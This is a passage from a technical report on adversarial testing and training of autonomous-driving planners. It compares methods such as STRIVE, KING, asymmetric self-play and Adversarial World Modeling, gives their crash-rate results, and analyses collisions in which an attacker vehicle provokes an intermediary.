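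Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. Without human data, the policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. This fell to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human driving and 0.6% with three hours. The collisions it caused were also less violent, with the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. In videos, the regularised policy kept longer following distances, which the planner in the three-car example did not, and avoided cutting in.

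These rates exclude collisions that were not the policy's fault. Subtracting these rates from the total collision rates gives the rates of the excluded collisions (own arithmetic).

| Human driving data | All collisions | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

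With small amounts of human data, other road users seem to have hit the policy's car more often than before, although the margins of error are about as large as some of these differences. The regularised policy drove more slowly, taking an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene instead of 38, so replayed cars may have run into it where real drivers would have braked. Still, if a planner braked for an attacker and was hit from behind, the collision would be counted in the last column, so the at-fault rate would not include this form of induced collision.

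The tests had no attacker. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the regularised policies were at fault for a collision in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute some of those collisions to replayed vehicles that cut in too abruptly for any response.

### A test for induced collisions

None of these studies is known to have counted induced collisions separately, so the effect of such regularisers on them can only be inferred. A straightforward direct test (own suggestion) would be to collect induced crashes in reactive traffic and sort them by whether they still happen in the rerun described earlier for the luring route, in which the planner does not react. A regularised planner should do better on crashes that disappear in the rerun and may do worse on those that remain. The tester should report the two groups separately, because an improvement in one could hide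 a decline in the other.

The attacker would also need to run a new search against the regularised planner, because that planner could pass the old scenes just by driving a little differently and still fail in new ones.

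## Training and planning against adversarial traffic

Developers can also train a planner on the crashes that attacks produce, or have it allow for hostile driving while it plans. Both approaches reduce crashes under the attacks they were built for. How much they help against induced collisions depends on which threats they model, and most focus on vehicles that head for the planner's vehicle.

### Training on crashes found beforehand

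Rempe and colleagues used STRIVE's scenarios to retune their rule-based planner. They tried many combinations of settings, such as the planner's top speed and how it estimates collision risk, and kept the combination that crashed least often. The table shows the results on scenes they did not use for tuning.

| Tuning | Crashes, regular scenes | Crashes, challenging scenes | Impact speed, challenging scenes |
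|---|---|---|---|
| Regular scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Regular and challenging scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Second mode, learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |
| Second mode, ideal switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.4 m/s |

Adding the challenging scenes to the tuning data made the planner crash less often in those scenes, but its remaining crashes were more violent and it crashed more often in regular driving. Rempe and colleagues explain that using one group of settings for both situations made the planner too aggressive in ordinary traffic. They therefore added a second group, tuned only on crash scenes, and a small network that selects which group to use based on the last two seconds of traffic.

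The ideal switch in the last row changes mode two seconds before the expected crash, and it did no better than the learned one. The main limitation was the planner, which couldn't change lanes, and none of the settings tested prevented most of the head-on crashes. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 35 challenging scenes, in which case 51.4% and 54.3% would differ by a single crash (own arithmetic).

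Hanselmann and colleagues retrained a planner that had learned by imitation. They attacked it with KING, using four vehicles per scene, and kept about 300 crashes that a rule-based expert could avoid. The expert knew the other vehicles' true positions and could forecast their motion accurately. The researchers recorded the expert's driving in 80% of these scenes as training data and held back the rest for testing. They also tested the planner at busy intersections in one CARLA town, where the traffic follows hand-written rules.

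| Data for further training | Crashes, held-back KING scenes | Crashes, intersections | Share of route completed, intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% |
| Regular driving | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% |
| Attacked scenes | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% |

The second row, further training on regular driving, is a useful control because the attackers in the held-back scenes repeat fixed paths, so a planner can escape by driving a little differently. That training alone got the planner through 43% of the scenes. Only the additional drop in the crash rate, to 28.6%, suggests that the planner learned anything from the attacked scenes.

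The intersection results are better evidence because nobody built those scenes around this planner. However, the scenes contain no attacker, so the results can't show whether the planner became harder to attack through other vehicles.

### A teacher that must solve its own scenarios

A fixed collection of crashes becomes less useful as the planner improves. In 2024, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, replaced it with two driving policies that learn together. The teacher creates dangerous scenes and the student tries to survive them. In simplified notation, the teacher's reward is

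$$R_T = C_{student} - C_{teacher} + \beta I$$

Here $C_{student}$ counts the student's cars that crash when teacher and student share a scene, and $C_{teacher}$ counts the cars that crash when the teacher drives all of them. The last term rewards realistic driving. The teacher therefore gains most from realistic scenes in which the student crashes but the teacher could avoid crashing. The adversarial cars' moves from one version of the scene are replayed in the other, so that the teacher can't attack the student and then drive gently when its own cars are at risk.

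Taken literally, this reward favours induced collisions (own analysis). The teacher gets twice as much reward for making two student cars hit each other as for hitting one with its own car, because two student cars crash instead of one. In the implementation, however, Zhang and colleagues assign each adversarial car a target, switch on the collision term only for that target, and add a reward for approaching it. An adversarial car that provokes an intermediary from a distance would therefore receive less reward than one that drives at its target.

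The student was tested on more than 100 hand-designed highway scenes it had not seen in training, with cut-ins, hard braking and similar dangers. It collided in 8.2% of cases, compared with 40.4% for a policy trained only by imitation and 12.7% for one trained on KING-style attacks.

### Turning the traffic model into an attacker

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete training method of this kind, Adversarial World Modeling (AWM). AWM starts from Plan-R1, an existing planner that builds its path as a sequence of short movements, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary of 1,024, much as a language model chooses words. A traffic model of the same design controls the other vehicles, and AWM turns this model into the attacker.

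They describe the training as a game. With $\pi$ for the planner, $w$ for the adversarial traffic model and $A$ for the set of attackers in a scene, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w,\,A}\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi,w,A)\big]\qquad\text{with } |A|\le 2 \text{ and } D(\pi,\pi_{ref})\le\epsilon$$

The utility $U$ rewards progress and deducts penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar failures. The planner is optimized to raise $U$, and the traffic to lower it. The first condition allows at most two attackers. The second, a trust region, limits how far training can move the planner from the original version, $\pi_{ref}$.

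Training the planner and the attackers at the same time is unstable, so Nie and colleagues train them in two stages. They first freeze the planner and train the attackers against it, then freeze the attackers and train the planner. They run each stage only once. When they tried updating both together, one run in three failed, and the training took 2.35 times as much computation and produced a weaker planner.

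Each vehicle has a role label, "background" or "attack". The network adds a learned vector for the label before the vehicles exchange information, and another before it chooses the vehicle's next movement. The background vector starts at zero, so the model begins by simulating ordinary traffic. Changing a vehicle's label to "attack" makes it hostile, while the others keep reacting to it as they would to any vehicle.

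The choice of attackers takes several steps:

1. AWM runs the scene with every vehicle in the background role. It scores each vehicle's threat to the planner from its distance, the time left before a collision, and whether it blocks the planner or cuts in. It deducts points for impossible motion or driving off the road.
2. It makes a shortlist of up to five vehicles. After the first, a vehicle gets in only if its threat exceeds that of the vehicles already listed at some point in the run, by a sufficient margin.
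3. A network picks the main attacker from the shortlist, and AWM runs the scene again with that vehicle attacking.
4. A second network picks the best partner, and a third estimates the probability that adding this partner would make things worse for the planner. If the probability is high enough, both attack.

AWM's shortlist makes crashes caused through an intermediary less likely (own analysis). In the three-car example, the intermediary is closer to the planner than the attacker is throughout the run. If distance dominates the threat score, AWM shortlists the intermediary first, and the attacker then adds nothing new to the list. AWM would so leave out the attacker and make the intermediary hostile, which turns the crash into a direct collision.

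### Dividing the credit between two attackers

Once AWM has chosen two attackers, it has to work out how much each contributed. With $U(A)$ for the planner's utility when the vehicles in $A$ attack, the leave-one-out credit of attacker $i$ and the credit of the team are

$$\Delta_i^{loo}=U(A\setminus\{i\})-U(A),\qquad \Delta^{team}=U(\varnothing)-U(A)$$

and the attacker's reward is a weighted sum of the two. "Leaving out" a vehicle means giving it the background label, so it stays in the scene and drives normally.

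If vehicle 1 brakes ahead of the planner, the planner loses some time by changing lanes. Vehicle 2 moving up in the next lane is harmless by itself, but when vehicle 1 also brakes, vehicle 2 blocks the planner's way out. The first row of the table gives invented numbers for this case, and the other rows show two alternatives. The rewards weight each kind of credit by one half.

| Case | No attack | 1 alone | 2 alone | Both | Leave-one-out, 1 and 2 | Team | Reward, 1 and 2 |
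|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2 harmless alone | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Vehicle 2 contributes nothing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.3 |

A method that tested each vehicle alone would rule out vehicle 2 in the first case, although it accounts for two thirds of the damage. In the second case, leave-one-out credit has the weakness described earlier for paired attackers, and the team credit makes up for it. The team credit is too high for vehicle 2 in the third case, but adding this vehicle doesn't make the planner perform worse, so the last step of the selection should reject it.

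This way of assigning credit suits induced collisions well. Relabelling an attacker and rerunning the scene is the first half of the counterfactual test, and unlike FailMaker's reruns, it keeps any intermediary in the scene. In AWM, an attacker that makes a bystander swerve into the planner gets full credit for the damage if it was shortlisted. But each rerun draws new random numbers, so comparing two single runs can be misleading even if the average is right.

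### Training the planner on its worst cases

In the second stage, the planner drives each scene in normal traffic, against the main attacker alone, and against the pair if there is one. For each attack $b$, AWM computes the planner's regret, which measures how much worse it does than the original planner under the same attack:

$$\Delta^b=U^b(\pi_{ref})-U^b(\pi)$$

If both versions crash in the same way, the regret is zero, so a scene with no way out doesn't dominate the training just because its utility is low. But zero regret doesn't prove that a scene is unsolvable, because a better planner might have avoided the crash.

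AWM then gives more weight to the attack with the higher regret. If that attack has probability $p$, its weight is

$$\min(1,\;p/\tau),\qquad \tau=0.25$$

and the other attack gets the rest. This is a form of conditional value at risk, a measure that averages only the worst outcomes, here the worst quarter. If the pair has a probability of 0.1 and causes the higher regret, its weight is 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.1. At a probability of 0.25 or more, the planner trains only on the pair.

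Two penalties replace the trust region, and both apply only in normal traffic. One grows when the planner's utility falls below the original planner's by more than a set allowance. The other limits changes in the planner's probability of choosing each movement. Unlike a smoothness penalty, neither directly discourages the planner from reacting strongly to an attack.

AWM also raises the penalty for whichever kind of failure most exceeds its limit under attack. The limits are 5% for collisions with other road users, 3% for collisions with static objects and 2% for leaving the road. These limits matter for the luring route because a planner that hits a barrier to avoid an attacker is still penalized for the crash.

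### What the training achieved

Nie and colleagues compared the trained planner with the original on nuPlan and on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles, pedestrians and dense traffic to nuPlan scenes. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort.

| Test | Plan-R1 | After AWM training |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes, replayed traffic | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, reactive traffic | 77.20 | 78.48 |
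| nuPlan, random scenes, replayed traffic | 91.23 | 91.22 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, reactive traffic | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan-LongTail | 34.89 | 40.70 |

The last test, which Nie and colleagues built themselves, consists of 80 scenes in which at least one pedestrian steps into the road. Adversarial training improved Plan-R1's results in seven of the eight types of scene. Plan-R1 still scored lower than PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner without adversarial training, which scored 45.93 on this test and 69.64 on InterPlan as a whole. The training made Plan-R1 better at difficult interactions, but other designs handle these particular ones better.

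Removing parts of the planner's training shows which of them mattered.

| Version | Hard scenes, replayed traffic | Random scenes, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original Plan-R1 | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Full training | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Attacks weighted by probability alone | 76.80 | 90.60 |
| Without the worst-case weighting | 77.40 | 90.55 |
| Without the normal-driving penalties | 80.20 | 88.60 |

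Without the emphasis on the worst cases, training against attackers produced no gain in the hard scenes. The normal-driving penalties barely reduced performance there and prevented a loss of about two points in random traffic.

The role-switching credit produced stronger attacks in the worst scenes than giving every attacker the same reward. Forcing two attackers into every scene disrupted the planner more but made the traffic less realistic. A KING-style search disrupted the planner even more, but it made the traffic even less realistic and led to more collisions among the background vehicles.

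In the two-attacker example that Nie and colleagues present in most detail, the planner gets through the scene in normal traffic. When the attackers are added, they narrow its path from two sides and cause a collision or a near miss. It is unclear which vehicle, if any, the planner hits. The main results also don't separate crashes with attackers from crashes with other vehicles, so they don't show whether the improvement comes from better handling of induced collisions.

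### Allowing for hostile drivers while planning

A planner can also consider attacks as it drives. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, use a diffusion model trained on normal traffic to predict what other road users will do. For each plan under consideration, they also steer the model towards predictions that collide with that plan. The planner then scores the plan on a mixture of both:

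$$J=(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{normal}[cost]+q\,\mathbb{E}_{hostile}[cost]$$

where $q$ is the weight of the hostile predictions.

Suppose that keeping speed carries a penalty of 0 if others drive normally and 100 if they are hostile, while easing off carries penalties of 3 and 20 (invented numbers). If the probability $q$ that others are hostile is 0.01, keeping speed is better, with an expected penalty of 1.0 against 3.2. If $q=0.1$, easing off is better, with 4.7 against 10. The better choice changes when $q$ is about 3.6%. A planner that considered only the worst case would always ease off.

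The hostile predictions cover vehicles that end up colliding with the plan, whatever the cause. In the three-car example, hard braking by the intermediary would be one such prediction, and the planner would fall back without needing any information about the attacker. On the luring route, the planner would score its swerve like any other plan, including the possibility that a car in the next lane gets in the way. The method may therefore protect against induced collisions without representing the chain of reactions behind them (own analysis). But without that chain, it can't treat the attacker's braking as an early sign that the intermediary is about to brake. Zhao and Soatto tested the method on pedestrians crossing unexpectedly and on a vehicle running a red light, which are direct threats.

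*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) instead limits how long the other vehicles are hostile. Its planner assumes that they may behave dangerously for a short initial period, as distracted drivers might, and cooperate afterwards. It treats traffic as a game in which each vehicle minimises its own cost, and looks for an equilibrium, where no vehicle can lower its cost by changing only its own driving.

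The length of the hostile period determines how cautious the planner is. Suppose the planner follows another car at 20 m/s, as in the three-car example, reacts 0.2 seconds after that car brakes, and brakes at 6 m/s². It assumes the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s² during the hostile period and then hold its speed. The table shows the gap the planner needs, calculated for this report.

| Assumed hostile period | Gap needed |
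|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.9 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 5.4 m |
| 2 seconds | 8.5 m |
| 2.5 seconds (the car ahead stops) | 12.3 m |

The planner in the example is 7 metres behind the intermediary, a gap that would look safe for any assumed braking time up to about 1.75 seconds. The intermediary brakes for 2.1 seconds before the crash. Replanning wouldn't help much, because by the time the braking had lasted longer than assumed, the planner would already be braking as hard as it does in the example.

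A game of this kind can represent an intermediary if the other vehicles' costs include avoiding each other. An attacker's dangerous move in the first period could then force a cooperative driver to dodge in the second. But if the planner assumes that all the other vehicles are hostile at first, it also treats the intermediary as an attacker in the first period. The planner could avoid this by treating one vehicle at a time as hostile and modeling the rest as protecting themselves throughout (own suggestion), but it would then have to solve a separate game for each possible attacker.

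### The cost in caution

A planner can avoid most attacks by driving slowly and keeping away from other vehicles, so fewer crashes under attack don't necessarily mean better driving. When Zhang and colleagues removed the teacher's incentive to create solvable scenes, the student collided in 2.1% of cases in the dangerous set, compared with 8.8% for the full method. In ordinary highway traffic, however, its collision rate rose from zero to 1.75%. They describe this student as overly cautious, with extreme and unnecessary evasive manoeuvres.

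How much this training worsens driving on normal highways also depends on the planner. Zhang and colleagues used their teacher to generate training data for two complete driving systems. One tracks other vehicles as separate objects, and the other estimates which parts of the road will be occupied. Both collided in more than half of the dangerous scenes when trained on ordinary highway traffic, and in none after training on the teacher's data. On normal highways, the object-tracking system then covered almost the same distance as the expert, while the occupancy system covered about 35% less than it had after ordinary training.

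AWM's trust region limits this loss but doesn't eliminate it. In normal traffic generated by the learned traffic model, the trained planner had a better collision score than Plan-R1 (93.4 against 89.2) but a worse progress score (83.6 against 87.9). Its overall score was higher, so the trade-off may well be worthwhile. Nie and colleagues also report slightly better progress in short simulated rollouts, which suggests the loss of progress depends on the test.

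Caution can also make induced collisions more likely (own analysis). If a planner learns in training to brake hard whenever a nearby car behaves oddly, an attacker can use that reaction to get the planner hit from behind, as in the earlier variant of the three-car example with the planner in the middle. A training method that penalises only closeness to the attacker would favour hard braking. Penalising rear-end crashes too would help, but only if the simulated followers brake as real drivers do.

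### Attackers the planner has not met

A planner trained against one attacker may learn only how that attacker behaves. Nie and colleagues tested seven planners in nuPlan's hard scenes against a version of AWM's attacker withheld from the planner's training, to check whether AWM's attackers exploit general weaknesses. The table shows four of the seven planners, and higher is better for both scores.

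| Planner | Overall score, normal traffic | Overall score, attacked | Collision score, normal traffic | Collision score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| Plan-R1 after AWM training | 77.7 | 74.5 | 93.4 | 91.5 |
| PLUTO | 76.6 | 73.6 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.5 | 64.2 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

The attack lowered the overall score of all seven planners, so it doesn't depend entirely on Plan-R1. Most of the loss came from slower progress and closer approaches rather than crashes, and PDM-Closed had a slightly better collision score under attack. The trained planner's overall score fell by 3.1 points, less than the original's 4.2 but more than the seven-planner average of 2.8. Its collision score fell further than the original's but stayed higher.

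Another comparison suggests that the protection is partly specific to the attackers used in training. In short rollouts, the training attackers lowered the planner's utility by 0.012 to 0.020, while attackers held back from training lowered it by 0.025 to 0.040. The held-back attackers may be stronger, but a developer who tested only against the familiar ones would have underestimated the damage by about half.

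Freezing the attackers makes this problem more likely, since the planner trains against attacks on an earlier version of itself. Nie and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error if the planner stays inside its trust region, but the limit is loose. Over 80 steps without discounting, its trust-region term is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0003 (own arithmetic). They also acknowledge that the proof assumes a stricter trust region than the penalties enforce.

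Both AWM versions share a design and a way of choosing attackers, so even the held-back version is fairly similar to the other. An attacker that never touches the planner would be a harder test. A developer could use the D4+ objective, in which two followers must collide while the lead car stays clear, and run a new search with the trained planner as the second follower. If the planner crashed less often than it did before training, at the same following distance, it would have learned something about other drivers' reactions. If it crashed less often only because it followed from farther behind, a fixed minimum gap might work as well, such as the 14 metres that was enough in the D4+ experiments.
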